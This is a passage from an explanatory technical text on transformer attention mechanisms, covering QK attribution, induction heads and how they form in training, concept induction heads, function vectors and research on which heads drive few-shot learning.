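Another case shows that the QK circuit can supply an answer by itself. When asked to answer yes or no to "The color of a banana is yellow?", the model output yes. With "red" instead of "yellow", it output no. The features that the relevant heads read from "banana" were fairly generic in both cases, but different heads attended from the colour word to "banana". One set attended when the colour matched the fruit and another when it didn't, and each set wrote a different answer. Strengthening a "red" feature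 and weakening a "yellow" one in the queries changed the yes to a no.

*Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) offers some independent support. It examined how a model with sparse attention produces "small" as the opposite of "large". Five pairs of keys and queries in late layers carried 80 percent of the influence between the two, and features for "opposite" and "large" drove the keys. Kamath and colleagues had found a similarly small group of heads for the French version of the task, where suppressing "opposite" features in the queries made the model produce synonyms instead.

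QK attribution explains attention scores, but a head's output depends on its attention weights, so explaining why the head attended to one position may require knowing why it did not attend to the others. Kamath and colleagues still had to look for these inhibiting effects by hand. The basic equation also leaves out rotary position information, and anything the autoencoder fails to capture ends up in the error terms. In one example, those terms hid the step the researchers most wanted to see.

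The interventions were also less precise than the explanations suggest. To stop the model from repeating "Sally", the experimenters had to alter about 3 to 10 percent of all heads. They suspect that later heads compensate, like the backup heads described earlier. When they froze the attention of all the other heads, they needed fewer than half as many changes.

Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, directly addressed the competition between positions. They split W_QK into paired singular directions, one for the query side and one for the key side, and estimated how much each earlier component's output along each direction affected the final attention weight. A signal that raises every position's score equally has no effect on this measure. They then removed the most influential signals one by one until the weight fell below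 a threshold. For rotary position embeddings, they applied the rotation to the residual vectors before comparing them, so each head needs only one matrix.

This cut the circuit for the Alice-and-Bob task in Gemma-2 2B to 215 connections, from about 7,100 in an earlier version that worked on scores. Not all of the remaining signals are readable. An automatic test found a description that worked better than chance for 63 percent of them in GPT-2 small, but only 31 percent in Gemma, the largest of the three models tested.

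### Finding the directions in which queries and keys match

Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, do without an autoencoder. They start from a property that might drive the match, such as belonging to the category the prompt asks for. They collect many queries, each with keys that have the property and keys that lack it, and compute

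ΔC = average of qᵀk over matching pairs − average of qᵀk over non-matching pairs

Here qᵀk is a d_head × d_head matrix of the products of each query entry with each key entry. If the two groups differ only in the chosen property, everything else cancels in the subtraction. A singular value decomposition of ΔC then gives the number of dimensions the head uses for the property and the matching directions in query space and key space.

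To check the method against a known answer, the researchers trained single heads on an artificial task. Each of 16 items carried two hidden labels and a payload, and the head had to find the item whose labels matched the query and return its payload. The method recovered the correct number of dimensions for both labels when the head had enough dimensions to hold them. The researchers then swapped the label directions between the correct item's key and another item's key, leaving the rest of each key unchanged. This moved all the attention to the other item, while swapping random directions had much less effect. When the labels together needed more dimensions than the head had, the head packed them into overlapping directions, and the method no longer separated them properly.

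Lee and colleagues studied heads in Llama 3.1 8B that attend to the items of a requested category in a list. Each of five categories, including fruits and animals, took up a single dimension. Swapping the keys of a fruit and an animal within this five-dimensional space moved much, but not all, of the attention to the animal, so the heads must also use something else.

Using prompts that placed nine objects in nine boxes and asked for one of them, the researchers found two separate subspaces. One had two or three dimensions and encoded the order of the pairs, and the other had nine or ten and encoded the identity of the object. Swapping both moved most of the attention. The researchers could also divide each score into parts due to order and identity, plus an unexplained remainder. The remainder is a useful check because a plausible feature may account for only a fraction of the score. The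 main drawback is that someone has to think of the property first.

### Behaviour that spans several heads

All these methods analyse one head at a time, but a single head may not always be the natural unit. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) splits the weight matrices of a small four-layer model into simple pieces that can span several heads. Any attention score is then the sum of contributions from pairs of query pieces and key pieces.

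One head in the model appeared to specialize in the previous token, which received about 60 percent of its attention. Several other heads in the same layer also attended to recent tokens. In all of these heads, the same query piece, active on 97 percent of tokens, interacted with the same key piece. Removing that query piece sharply reduced their attention to recent tokens, while removing any other query piece made no visible difference.

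The heads' OV circuits seemed to read largely different parts of the residual stream, which would let the layer copy more information from the previous token than one head could. Bushnaq and colleagues call this evidence weak. If the heads do read different parts, ablating only the apparent previous-token head would remove just some of that information.

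## Induction heads and the copying of repeated patterns

The passphrase prompt ends with "the passphrase is", and the model has to continue with the random code "k7w2p" from the start of the prompt. Attention heads called induction heads can do this. If the current token is A, and B came right after A earlier in the context, they raise the logit of B. Researchers write this rule as [A][B] … [A] → [B].

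At the final "is", the rule gives "k", because "k" followed the earlier "is". Once the software appends "k", the rule gives "7", and so on to the end of the code. The rule works for any A and B. Elhage and colleagues discovered induction heads in small models with two attention layers and no feed-forward layers.

### A circuit of two heads

An induction head depends on a head in an earlier layer. Suppose the first "k" is at position 5, the "7" after it is at position 6, and the second "k" is at position 40.

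1. In an early layer, a previous-token head attends from position 6 to position 5 and copies information about "k" into the vector at position 6. That vector now represents a "7" with a "k" before it. The head does the same at every other position.
2. In a later layer, the induction head builds its query at position 40 from "k". Its key at position 6 comes from the copied information, which also represents "k", so the two match and position 6 gets a high weight.
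3. The induction head's OV circuit copies "7" from position 6 to position 40, which raises the logit of "7".

This is a case of K-composition. If e is the embedding of "k", and W_prev is the OV matrix of the previous-token head, the part of the score that produces the match is

s = e W_QK (e W_prev)ᵀ / √d_head

Both sides contain "k", so W_QK only has to compare a token with a transformed copy of itself. The "7" does not appear in this term and matters only to the OV circuit. This separation lets one head handle pairs of tokens that never occurred together in training.

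Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, also saw signs of a different circuit in GPT-2. In this circuit, an early head attends from the second "k" to the first and copies the first one's position number. The induction head then adds one to that number and attends to the token at the resulting position. This only works in models that add position information to the residual stream, and most recent models do not.

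Olsson and colleagues define induction heads by their behaviour, since the wiring can differ. They give the model a sequence of random tokens and then repeat it. During the repeat, an induction head must attend to the token that followed the current token's earlier occurrence and raise that token's logit. Because the tokens are random, statistics learned in training can't explain the result. Heads pass this test to varying degrees, so any cutoff is somewhat arbitrary.

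Matching a single token isn't always enough to identify the next one. In the code "k7wk2", both "7" and "2" follow a "k". About a quarter of all random five-character codes contain a repeated character, so a model that copies codes reliably has to match longer stretches of text.

### Why the standard circuit needs two layers

In the first attention layer, the key at position 6 can depend only on "7" and its position, so it doesn't indicate that "k" came before. The head could attend to the first "k" instead, but the value there contains no information about "7".

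Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024), in *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task*, proved that a one-layer transformer can solve the task only if the product hmp grows at least in proportion to the length of the context, where h is the number of heads, m is the number of entries in each vector and p is the number of bits per entry. A two-layer transformer can solve it with a fixed number of heads and dimensions, and a precision that grows only with the logarithm of the length.

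The proof uses a puzzle in which Alice holds k random bits and Bob wants to know one of them. Only Alice can send a message, and she doesn't know which bit Bob wants. She then has to send at least k bits. Sanford and colleagues translate the puzzle into a sequence of tokens:

e₁ f₁ e₂ f₂ … e_k f_k ?

The f's are Alice's bits. Bob wants one of them, so he sets the e just before it to "?" and all the other e's to 0. The token after the earlier "?" is then the bit he wants, so a transformer that performs induction would output it.

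In a one-layer transformer, each position's contribution to a head's output depends only on its own token and position. Alice can therefore add up the contributions of her tokens without knowing Bob's. She sends him the totals, which take roughly hmp bits, and he adds his own part and computes the output. If hmp could stay small as k grew, Alice's message would be shorter than any that can solve the puzzle. The argument fails with a second layer, because the vectors at Alice's positions would then contain information about Bob's tokens.

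The proof concerns how model size must grow with context length, so it does not exclude every one-layer solution in practice. A model with 12 heads, 768 dimensions and 16-bit numbers has an hmp (the product of these three values) of about 147,000, which is large enough to allow one for contexts of a few thousand tokens. However, one-layer models have failed to learn the task in training experiments. *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025), a collection of transformer constructions, notes that a similar argument limits one-layer models' ability to recognise correctly nested brackets.

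Matching longer stretches of text does not require many more layers. Earlier work showed that three layers with one head each can match any fixed number of preceding tokens, and *What One Cannot, Two Can* (2025) proves that two are enough.

### The jump in context use during training

In 2022, Olsson and colleagues argued that induction heads might be responsible for most in-context learning, which they defined as the fall in loss as the context grows. They studied 34 transformers and measured how much lower the loss was at token 500 than at token 50.

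In models with more than one layer, this difference was below 0.15 until about 2.5 billion training tokens. By 5 billion it had reached about 0.4, where it stayed for the rest of training. A difference of 0.4 means the typical probability of the correct token is about 1.5 times as high at token 500 as at token 50. Induction heads appeared during the same period. The one-layer model developed no induction heads and little in-context learning.

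The change was visible in individual predictions on the first paragraph of *Harry Potter*. The models became much better at completing "Dursleys" after it had occurred once. They became worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before. Both effects are what one would expect from the induction rule.

Two things that appear together need not be cause and effect, so Olsson and colleagues also changed the architecture. They let each head blend the key at a position with the key before it:

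k′ⱼ = λkⱼ + (1 − λ)kⱼ₋₁

Each head learned its own value of λ, between 0 and 1, during training. The key at "7" can then include "k" without help from an earlier layer. With this change, one-layer models also developed in-context learning, and deeper models developed it earlier in training. The result shows that the one-layer models had lacked the access to the preceding token that they needed, but it does not show that larger models use the same mechanism for everything they gain from context.

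The strongest evidence comes from ablation. When Olsson and colleagues removed the induction heads from small attention-only models, almost all of the in-context learning disappeared. Removing them also clearly reduced in-context learning in small models with feed-forward layers, but the researchers considered this only suggestive evidence that induction heads were the main mechanism.

"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" included no ablations for its large models, which went up to 13 billion parameters, and rated the evidence there as correlational. It also had only about 15 snapshots of each large model during training. The paper noted that the models might be learning at this stage to combine heads across layers in general, which would produce induction heads along with other circuits that use the context. A constant difference of 0.4 in loss could also hide later changes, because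 the loss at token 50 kept improving. Whether induction heads drive learning from examples in a prompt is a separate dispute.

Ablating one head at a time can also miss induction heads that duplicate each other. Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024), in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, trained a two-layer model to label an image by reading the label of a matching image earlier in the sequence. All eight heads in the second layer showed some induction behaviour. Accuracy was about 98 percent with only the strongest of these heads, and also with only the other seven, so removing just the strongest head might wrongly suggest that it hardly mattered.

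Singh and colleagues also found three previous-token heads, each of which was enough on its own for at least one of the strongest induction heads to perform above chance. The two-head circuit is therefore best understood as two roles, each of which several heads may share.

### "Aunt Sally" in a production model

The "Aunt Sally" prompt from the previous section ends with a second "Aunt", so it is a natural example of [A][B] … [A]. When Kamath and colleagues removed a feature for aunts' and uncles' names from the keys, Claude 3.5 Haiku no longer copied "Sally", though it still predicted an aunt's name.

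Kamath and colleagues also studied the earlier step, in which information about "Aunt" reaches "Sally". A small group of heads attended from "Sally" to the first "Aunt" and turned an "Aunt" feature there into a feature at "Sally" meaning that the previous token was "Aunt". These heads serve as the previous-token head.

The previous-token head in the textbook circuit finds its target by position alone, but in Haiku the attention scores depended mostly on what the tokens were. A "first name" feature in the query at "Sally" matched a feature in the key at "Aunt" that responds to titles before names, such as "Aunt" and "Mr." The analysis did not include position, so it doesn't show how much the tokens' adjacency also contributed.

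The match between the second "Aunt" and "Sally" is also broader than the textbook rule, because it relies on a feature for names of aunts and uncles. If the story had also mentioned an Uncle Bob, that feature could not have distinguished Bob from Sally. The model would have needed a more specific match, such as the one Kamath and colleagues found between "Mary" and "token after 'Mary'" in the "Aunt Mary Sue" prompt. Position could also help by favouring the most recent name, a possibility they left for later work.

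### Counting within the context

The induction rule is ambiguous when different tokens have followed A. In the sequence A B A C A B A, for example, B followed A twice and C followed it once. One option is to copy whatever followed the most recent earlier A, which gives B. Another is to apply the counting formula for n-grams to the prompt instead of the training text:

P(B | A) = 2/3

P(C | A) = 1/3

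An induction head can do this counting with one weighted average. If it attends equally to the three positions that come right after an A, each gets a weight of 1/3. The values there represent B, C and B, so the output is two parts B to one part C.

Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2024), in *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads*, tested whether transformers learn to do this. They trained small attention-only models on Markov chains, sequences in which the probabilities for the next token depend only on the current one. Most experiments used two or three different tokens. Every sequence had its own randomly drawn probabilities, so the model had to estimate them from the context.

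The two-layer models began by giving every token the same probability. Then they gave each token a probability equal to its overall frequency in the context, which for the example above would be 4/7 for A, 2/7 for B and 1/7 for C. After a long plateau, they switched quickly to using bigram counts, which one-layer models never did, and came close to the best possible loss. By then, heads in the first layer attended to the previous token, and heads in the second layer attended to tokens that had followed earlier copies of the current one.

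When the next token in a sequence depended on the last two, models with three heads per layer added a fourth stage and learned to count trigrams. Models with one head per layer did no better than predicting from bigrams.

In the example, plain counting gives a second A in a row a probability of zero, although three observations are too few to rule that out. When all transition probabilities are equally likely beforehand, the best estimate adds one to every count. With three possible tokens, this gives 3/6 for B, 2/6 for C and 1/6 for A.

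D'Angelo, Yüksel and colleagues (2026), in *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams*, showed that a two-layer circuit can make this kind of correction. Earlier theory had mostly assumed that an induction head attends only to exact matches. With less extreme scores, it also gives some weight to partial matches. In a simplified form of their equation, the probability of token w is

P(w) = (c/V + Σⱼ exp(βmⱼ)[xⱼ = w]) / (c + Σⱼ exp(βmⱼ))

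Here j runs over the positions that have enough text before them to compare. The term mⱼ is the number of tokens just before j that match the corresponding tokens at the end of the context, and β sets how strongly a match raises the score. The bracket is 1 if the token at j is w and 0 otherwise. V is the vocabulary size, and c is the weight on a special token at the start of the text, or zero if there is none.

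For A B A C A B A, the equation gives:

| Method | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match one token, exact matches only | 0 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| Match one token, β = 2 | 0.12 | 0.59 | 0.29 |
| Match one token, exact matches plus start token | 0.17 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| Match two tokens, β = 2 | 0.05 | 0.11 | 0.84 |

In the third row, the weight on the start token has the same effect as adding one to the count of each of the three tokens. A start token can serve as an attention sink, but here it also keeps the estimate from becoming too confident.

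The last row favours C because the sequence ends in "B A", and C followed the only earlier "B A". Exact matching would give C a probability of 1 based on that one case. Softer matching still gives B some probability, since B followed an A that had a different token before it. This resembles backoff, but the model blends long and short matches instead of choosing one. It can also use a match that skips a token.

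D'Angelo and colleagues then trained transformers on chains with five possible tokens, where each token depended on the previous two. Models without a start token spread their attention over partial matches. Models with a start token used it to add extra counts, and their predictions came close to the best possible. In a harder version, contexts that ended in the same token tended to have similar continuations. Here the models combined both methods and predicted better than any fixed number of added counts the researchers tried. They also gave more weight to a match on the most recent token than to one on the token before it.

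A standard two-layer transformer with feed-forward layers learned the same circuit, so the result does not depend on the simplified architecture used in the proof. The setting still differs greatly from ordinary text, where the vocabulary has many thousands of tokens and the number of relevant preceding tokens varies.

### How the circuit forms

The two heads seem to depend on each other. The information the previous-token head writes is useless until another head reads it, and the induction head has nothing to match until that information exists. Training changes weights only in directions that reduce the loss, so it is not obvious how either head could form first.

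Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, worked this out for a simplified case. Their model has two attention layers with one head each. It receives N item-label pairs, followed by one of the items again, and has to output that item's label. The items and labels are random vectors, so memorising them doesn't help.

The researchers at ETH Zürich proved that, under their assumptions, training can move the weights in only 19 independent directions, however large the model is. In experiments, only three of these directions had grown large by the end of training, and together they formed an induction head:

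- α makes each label attend to the item before it.
- β makes the final item attend to the label that has a matching item before it.
- γ passes the retrieved label to the output.

When Muşat and colleagues allowed only these three to change, the circuit formed in much the same way and even slightly faster.

The three numbers grow in reverse order, starting from the output. An untrained head spreads its attention evenly, so it returns an average of everything in the context. The correct label makes up about 1/N of that average, so outputting the average is slightly better than outputting nothing. γ therefore grows first, in a time proportional to N.

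Next, β grows. The untrained first head also returns an average, and the average at each label includes the item before it. Because of the causal mask, an item contributes most to the average at its own label, the first label that can attend to it. This gives the second head a faint signal to match on. A longer context again dilutes the signal, so β takes time proportional to N² to grow. Once β and γ have grown, any improvement in the first head directly improves the output, so α grows quickly. Total training time is therefore quadratic in the number of pairs, N.

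The proof of the 19 directions assumes that all weights start at zero, that each training step uses the average over all possible data, and that no direction in the space of items, labels or positions is special. It also uses an architecture that keeps each layer's output separate instead of adding it to the residual stream. The proof of the quadratic time further assumes that only α, β and γ can change, that training proceeds in infinitely small steps, that all input vectors are at right angles to one another, and that the question is always about the last pair. Experiments in the simplified model agreed with the predicted time, but the formula does not predict the time for a language model. In ordinary text, repeated words often cluster together, which may make the effective context much shorter than the full one. Muşat and colleagues suggest studying this further.

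Edelman and colleagues likewise found, in their own simplified model, that the second layer starts to learn before the first. They also found that an easier solution can delay the circuit. When they changed the training data so that overall token frequencies did not help with prediction, the models learned bigram counting much faster, even when tested on the original data. In the original training data, the frequencies offered a partial solution that reduced the pressure to find a better one.

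Singh and colleagues studied the sudden drop in loss by fixing some of the model's internal values throughout training. They identified three parts that each develop smoothly but together produce the abrupt change. One of them copies the label to the output, a step that most earlier work had treated as easy compared with finding the match. Before the drop, their model had learned to choose one of the two labels in the context but not which one was right, so its accuracy was 50 percent. Models trained with only one active head in the second layer all learned the task eventually, but later than a model with all eight, so extra heads may speed up learning even if the finished model doesn't need them.

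### Attention that depends on the particular context

Induction heads attend to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token, so where they attend depends on the context. Other heads behave fairly consistently each time the same tokens appear. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (Adler, Byers and Crovella, 2026) introduces a way to measure this difference.

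They ran a model on a large collection of text and recorded how much attention each head gave, on average, from one vocabulary entry to another, for instance from "the" to "key". They also recorded the average output that the head would read from each entry. For a new context, these averages predict the head's output as

predicted output = Σₜ âₜ μₜ

where t runs over the vocabulary entries in the context, μₜ is the average output for t, and âₜ is the average attention from the current token to t, rescaled so that the weights sum to one. This is the head's "mean field". It ignores word order, so shuffling the context leaves it unchanged. The deviation is one minus the cosine of the angle between the predicted and actual output, and is zero if they point the same way.

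Adler and colleagues first replaced attention outputs with these predictions in snapshots of three Pythia models, with 160 million to 12 billion parameters. During roughly the first 100 training steps, the replacement had almost no effect on the loss, although training lowered the loss by more than three. What the models had learned by then did not depend on word order. From about step 128, or 270 million tokens, the replacement raised the loss, and its effect grew rapidly as induction heads formed. The change came at the same point in all three models despite the 75-fold difference in size.

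By the end of training, the larger models had a lower loss than the smaller ones, but with the replacement their losses were similar. This suggests that much of the larger models' advantage comes from using the particular context better. The experiment covered only the 1,000 most frequent tokens, which make up about 65 percent of the text. As with ablation, some of the damage in the later snapshots may come from giving the upper layers inputs they never normally receive.

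When GPT-2 read a passage of 128 tokens twice in a row, the average deviation rose sharply at the start of the second copy, just as the loss fell. The head whose deviation rose most was a known induction head. On prompts that repeated part of a random sequence, replacing attention with its mean field raised the loss by 9.2, compared with 2.4 on ordinary text. Most of the deviation on the repeated sequences came from where the heads attended, and little from unusual content at the positions they read.

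The researchers then averaged each head's output over many contexts for each current token and ranked all 144 heads of GPT-2 by their deviation on ordinary text. Three induction heads were in the top twenty, while the previous-token heads that supply them were near the bottom.

The previous-token heads rank low even though they depend entirely on token order, which the mean field ignores. Its prediction for these heads is poor in any single context. But a head that always reads the preceding token has an average output that reflects which tokens usually come before the current one, and the mean field captures that, so the errors cancel out across contexts. They do not cancel for an induction head, because the position it attends to depends on what the particular text has repeated.

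Adler and colleagues hypothesize that other lookup circuits work in the same way. An early head labels every position by a fixed rule, regardless of what information will be useful at later tokens, and a later head uses the labels to find the information relevant to the current token. The circuit that completes "Alice and Bob" sentences is consistent with this hypothesis, since the heads that detect repeated names ranked low and the heads that copy a name ranked high.

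A head can rank high without being an induction head. Five of the top twenty heads mainly carry information about position, and the researchers could not work out what three others do. The induction head that responded most strongly to the repeated passages was not in the top twenty. In the smallest Pythia model, the correlation between a head's deviation and its score on the induction test rose from near zero to 0.71 as induction heads formed. It then declined, probably because other heads had also learned to use the context.

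## Copying meaning and tasks instead of tokens

Literal induction can only repeat tokens that are already in the context. Suppose a prompt lists some French terms, then their English translations in the same order, and the next term to translate is "pommes de terre". The answer, "potatoes", begins with the token "pot", which appears nowhere in the prompt. The French and English terms also have different numbers of tokens.

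A prompt can also show a pattern only through examples, as in "Apple → Red, Lime → Green, Corn →". Language models can complete this with "Yellow", but the induction rule would promote "Red" and "Green" because those tokens followed the earlier arrows.

To translate the list, a head has to pass on what a word means, and to complete the colour prompt, the last position needs information about the task the examples share. Researchers have found attention heads that pass on each kind of information.

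### Heads that copy whole words

In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) looked for heads that copy a word as a unit, which they call concept induction heads. They used words and names that consist of several tokens, such as "waxwing", which splits into "w", "ax" and "wing". A test prompt for "waxwing" contained a sequence of random tokens, then "waxwing", then the same sequence again and a final "w". In an altered version, they replaced the first half with other random tokens, so there was no earlier "waxwing" to copy. They then ran the model on the altered prompt and patched in each head's output from the original prompt, at the position just before the final "w".

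A head that copies one token at a time would promote "w" from that position. If the patch also makes "ax" more likely as the token after "w", the head has probably passed on information about the whole word. The researchers therefore scored each head by the average, over 1,024 names and other terms, of

P(second token | head patched) − P(second token | altered prompt)

To find ordinary induction heads, which they call token induction heads, they replaced the word with random tokens and measured how much the probability of the first random token rose.

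The two rankings overlapped little at the top in any of the four models tested, each with about seven or eight billion parameters. The concept heads also weren't simply copying several tokens in a row. When random tokens replaced the word, the largest gain for a second token was at most a third of what the best concept heads achieved with real words.

The two groups attended to different tokens. Before copying "windowpane" (tokenized as "window", "p", "ane"), token induction heads in Llama 2 7B attended to "window", while concept induction heads attended to "ane". The last token is a sensible place to read the word's meaning because, under the causal mask, its vector is the first that can include information from all three tokens. A few heads did some of both.

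Feucht and colleagues then removed each group by mean ablation. Their prompts gave a list of ten words and the start of a second list, which repeated the words, translated them into English, or gave synonyms or antonyms. In Llama 2 7B, removing concept induction heads lowered accuracy on translations, synonyms and antonyms but not on verbatim copying. When token induction heads were removed instead, the model could no longer copy lists of random tokens, but it could still do the tasks that depend on meaning. It could copy a list of English words after either ablation, since each group was enough on its own.

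Psychologists call this pattern a double dissociation. It is stronger evidence than a single ablation because general damage to the model would not explain why each ablation spares a different task.

Removing 32 token induction heads also made models paraphrase text they were asked to copy. When asked to repeat a literary sentence, Llama 2 7B kept most of the meaning but left out "not without pleasure" and rearranged the rest. Llama 3 8B rewrote a short Python loop in a more compact form. The researchers compare this to a rare reading disorder in which people grasp a word's meaning without access to its spelling or sound, as when one patient read "canary" as "parrot".

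The separation was less clear in Pythia 6.9B. It was also weaker for single-token words, so token induction heads may help with some tasks that depend on meaning.

The output of concept induction heads does not seem to be tied to one language. The researchers took the outputs of the top 80 concept heads from a prompt that translated "child" from Spanish into Italian and patched them into a prompt that translated a different word from Japanese into Chinese. Llama 2 7B then often produced the Chinese word for "child", so the patch had changed which word the model translated but not the language it translated into.

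If these heads read meaning from the residual stream, their OV circuits should be able to separate meaning from everything else stored there. Feucht, Wallace and Bau (2025), in *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces*, added up the OV matrices of the 80 strongest concept heads and multiplied the model's word vectors by the result. They then tried sums such as

Athens − Greece + China ≈ Beijing

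The nearest word vector was the right one in 80 percent of cases, compared with 47 percent for the untransformed vectors. The same procedure with token heads worked better for changes of spelling, such as turning "code" into "coding", but it was still unreliable for some simple ones. The wrong answer was often one of the words in the sum.

### Matching by sound and reversing a meaning

A head can also use an inexact match to find a token and then copy that token exactly. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026), an Anthropic paper about a tool for browsing the behaviour of attention heads, describes such a head in Claude 3.5 Haiku. In a rhyming text, the head attended strongly from "gleam" to the line break after "dream". "Gleam" had not occurred earlier in the text, so the standard induction rule had nothing to match.

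QK attribution, the method described earlier for splitting attention scores into features, showed that the match was by sound. A query feature for an "ee" sound at the end of a line matched a key feature for a line break after such a sound. The OV circuit then promoted the token it read, as in ordinary induction. Here that token was a line break, which is a good prediction after a rhyme.

Luger and colleagues found other heads that match words across languages, match antonyms, or match the first items of two lists. Literal copying was common among induction heads in early layers, and looser matching appeared in the middle layers. The usual induction score counts only matches between identical tokens, so it can miss heads that match more loosely. Most experiments that ablate "induction heads" choose them by such a score.

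The evidence for the rhyming head comes from a detailed analysis of one example. Luger and colleagues stress that a head's behaviour on a narrow set of prompts rarely matches its behaviour across ordinary text.

Third, a head may change a meaning as it moves it. Claude 3.5 Haiku completes the French prompt "Le contraire de "petit" est" ("The opposite of 'small' is") with "grand". Kamath and colleagues found that a small group of heads is responsible, and that suppressing "opposite" features in the heads' queries makes the model produce synonyms instead. The researchers had suspected that some heads reverse meanings in this way, but could not explain how such heads would become active on the right prompts.

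The model's new predictions included "petit" and near-synonyms such as "faible" ("weak"). Weakening features for adjectives in the keys had a similar but smaller effect. The model could evidently still use the meaning of "petit" after losing the instruction to reverse it, so the instruction is a separate piece of information that the model also has to get from the context.

### Vectors that represent a task

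The word "contraire" states the task in the French prompt, but in the colour prompt the model has to infer the task from "Apple → Red, Lime → Green". Learning a task from a few examples in the prompt is called few-shot learning. Two research groups found in 2023 that a single vector can hold much of what a model learns this way.

Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, ran a model on the examples followed by an unrelated query, "Plum →", and saved the vector at the final arrow in a middle layer. They then ran the model on "Corn →" with no examples, and replaced the vector at the arrow in the same layer with the saved one. Because the saved vector came from a different query, it contained nothing about corn. Across 18 tasks, replacing the vector preserved about 80 to 90 percent of the accuracy the models had with real examples. Without examples or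 the saved vector, accuracy was 10 to 20 percent.

In a harder test, they left the examples in the prompt but inserted a vector from a different task. For example, the prompt contained examples of picking the last item of a list, and the vector came from prompts about picking the first. The model picked the first item 78 percent of the time, even though its later layers could still attend to the examples. All of these tasks were simple and had one-token answers.

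Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, identified the attention heads that supply such a vector. They scored each head in three steps:

1. They ran the model on many prompts with correct examples of a task, and averaged the head's output at the last position.
2. They shuffled the answers in the examples, so that "hot" might go with "short" and "tall" with "cold". The examples then no longer showed the task.
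3. They replaced the head's output on a shuffled prompt with the average from step 1, and measured how much more likely the correct answer became:

score = P(correct | shuffled, head replaced) − P(correct | shuffled)

For instance, if the replacement raises the probability of the correct answer on the shuffled prompt from 5 percent to 12 percent, the head scores 0.07. The head's function-vector score is the average of these scores over tasks. GPT-J, a model with six billion parameters, has 448 heads, and the researchers used the ten with the highest scores. A task's function vector is the sum of those ten heads' average outputs for that task. At the last position, the heads attended mainly to the answers in the examples.

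Todd and colleagues added function vectors to the residual stream about a third of the way through the model. With no examples in the prompt, this raised average accuracy on six tasks from 6 to 58 percent for GPT-J and from 8 to 84 percent for Llama 2 70B. The tests included only queries that the model could answer with ten examples. The antonym vector also worked in ordinary sentences. After an opening such as 'The word "x", means', it raised the share of answers containing the antonym from 1.5 to 55 percent.

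A function vector is the same for every query in a task, so it can't contain the answer. It has to trigger a computation in later layers, which would explain why adding it near the end of the model had little effect. The model therefore gives a country's capital by combining a task from the context with a fact stored in its weights.

*The Dual-Route Model of Induction* shows that in translation, concept induction heads determine which word is translated and function-vector heads determine the output language. Feucht and colleagues patched the outputs of function-vector heads from a French-to-English prompt into a German-to-Russian one, and the model translated the German word into English instead of Russian. When they patched concept induction heads, the word changed but the language stayed the same. The two groups of heads overlap, though. In both Llama models, the highest-scoring concept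 head was also the highest-scoring function-vector head.

Some tasks still require copying a token from the prompt. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) tested patterns such as ABA, where the third item repeats the first, and ABB, where it repeats the second. Without examples, Gemma 2 2B followed the ABA rule 1 percent of the time and the ABB rule 11 percent. Adding a strongly amplified function vector raised these figures to 86 and 89 percent, while random vectors of the same size reduced accuracy. Accuracy fell to 13 and 29 percent when the function vector was added but nine heads that fetch the item selected by the rule were disabled, which shows that the vector supplied the rule and other heads were needed to carry it out.

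A task can also be spread over several heads. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) used examples in which every sum was one too high, such as "1 + 1 = 3". At the equals sign, a group of heads wrote the instruction to add one. Each head promoted only some of the right numbers, and together they shifted every answer by one.

Some heads that respond to the examples reduce accuracy. Wang (2026), in *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations*, tested three Pythia models on artificial rules for labelling pairs of numbers. Some of the heads sensitive to the example labels supported the correct label, and others suppressed it. Removing the suppressing heads raised accuracy by 2.4 to 6.8 percentage points. In the smallest model, on one of the two families of rules, removing the supporting heads and removing the suppressing heads had opposite effects of nearly equal size. Removing both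 changed almost nothing on average.

Wang chose the candidate heads with a different test than Todd and colleagues did. The models were also not good at these tasks, and the smallest got 55 percent right on those rules, where guessing gives 50. The result is still a reason for caution about ablating whole groups of heads, because large opposing effects within a group can mostly cancel out. The roles also depended on the task, as one group that suppressed correct labels under a number rule supported correct answers on an antonym task.

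Averaging over many prompts also hides the effect of any single example. *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up* (2026) therefore computes a separate function vector for each prompt by adding up the heads' outputs on that prompt alone, then tests whether this vector can make the model perform the task without the examples.

### Which heads drive few-shot learning?

Induction heads and function-vector heads offer competing explanations of few-shot learning. Crosbie and Shutova (2024) argued for induction heads in *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*. They ranked the heads of two models by how strongly each showed the induction pattern on repeated random tokens, then replaced the outputs of the top 1 or 3 percent with averages. As a control, they removed the same number of random heads from the same layers.

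In most of their artificial tasks, the model saw examples labelled "Foo" or "Bar" and had to label a new one. Guessing would be right half the time. With ten examples, Llama 3 8B had the following accuracy, in percent:

| Sequences labelled "Foo" | All heads | Without 1% induction | Without 1% random | Without 3% induction | Without 3% random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alternating letters (X H X H) | 91.3 | 59.7 | 85.9 | 51.5 | 79.7 |
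| One letter, then a repeated one (V D D D) | 91.5 | 67.9 | 86.5 | 52.9 | 84.6 |
| Symmetric letters (X B V B X) | 80.4 | 53.0 | 74.6 | 50.7 | 71.5 |
| A fruit and an animal (grape shark) | 99.4 | 96.2 | 99.3 | 69.4 | 98.3 |

The largest drop after removing 1 percent of heads was 31.6 percentage points. InternLM2 20B lost up to 18 points on the ten-example tasks. On a standard test of recognizing subjective sentences, removing 1 percent of the heads reduced the benefit Llama got from ten examples by 64 percent, while removing random heads reduced it by 12 percent. There was no such difference on a hate-speech test.

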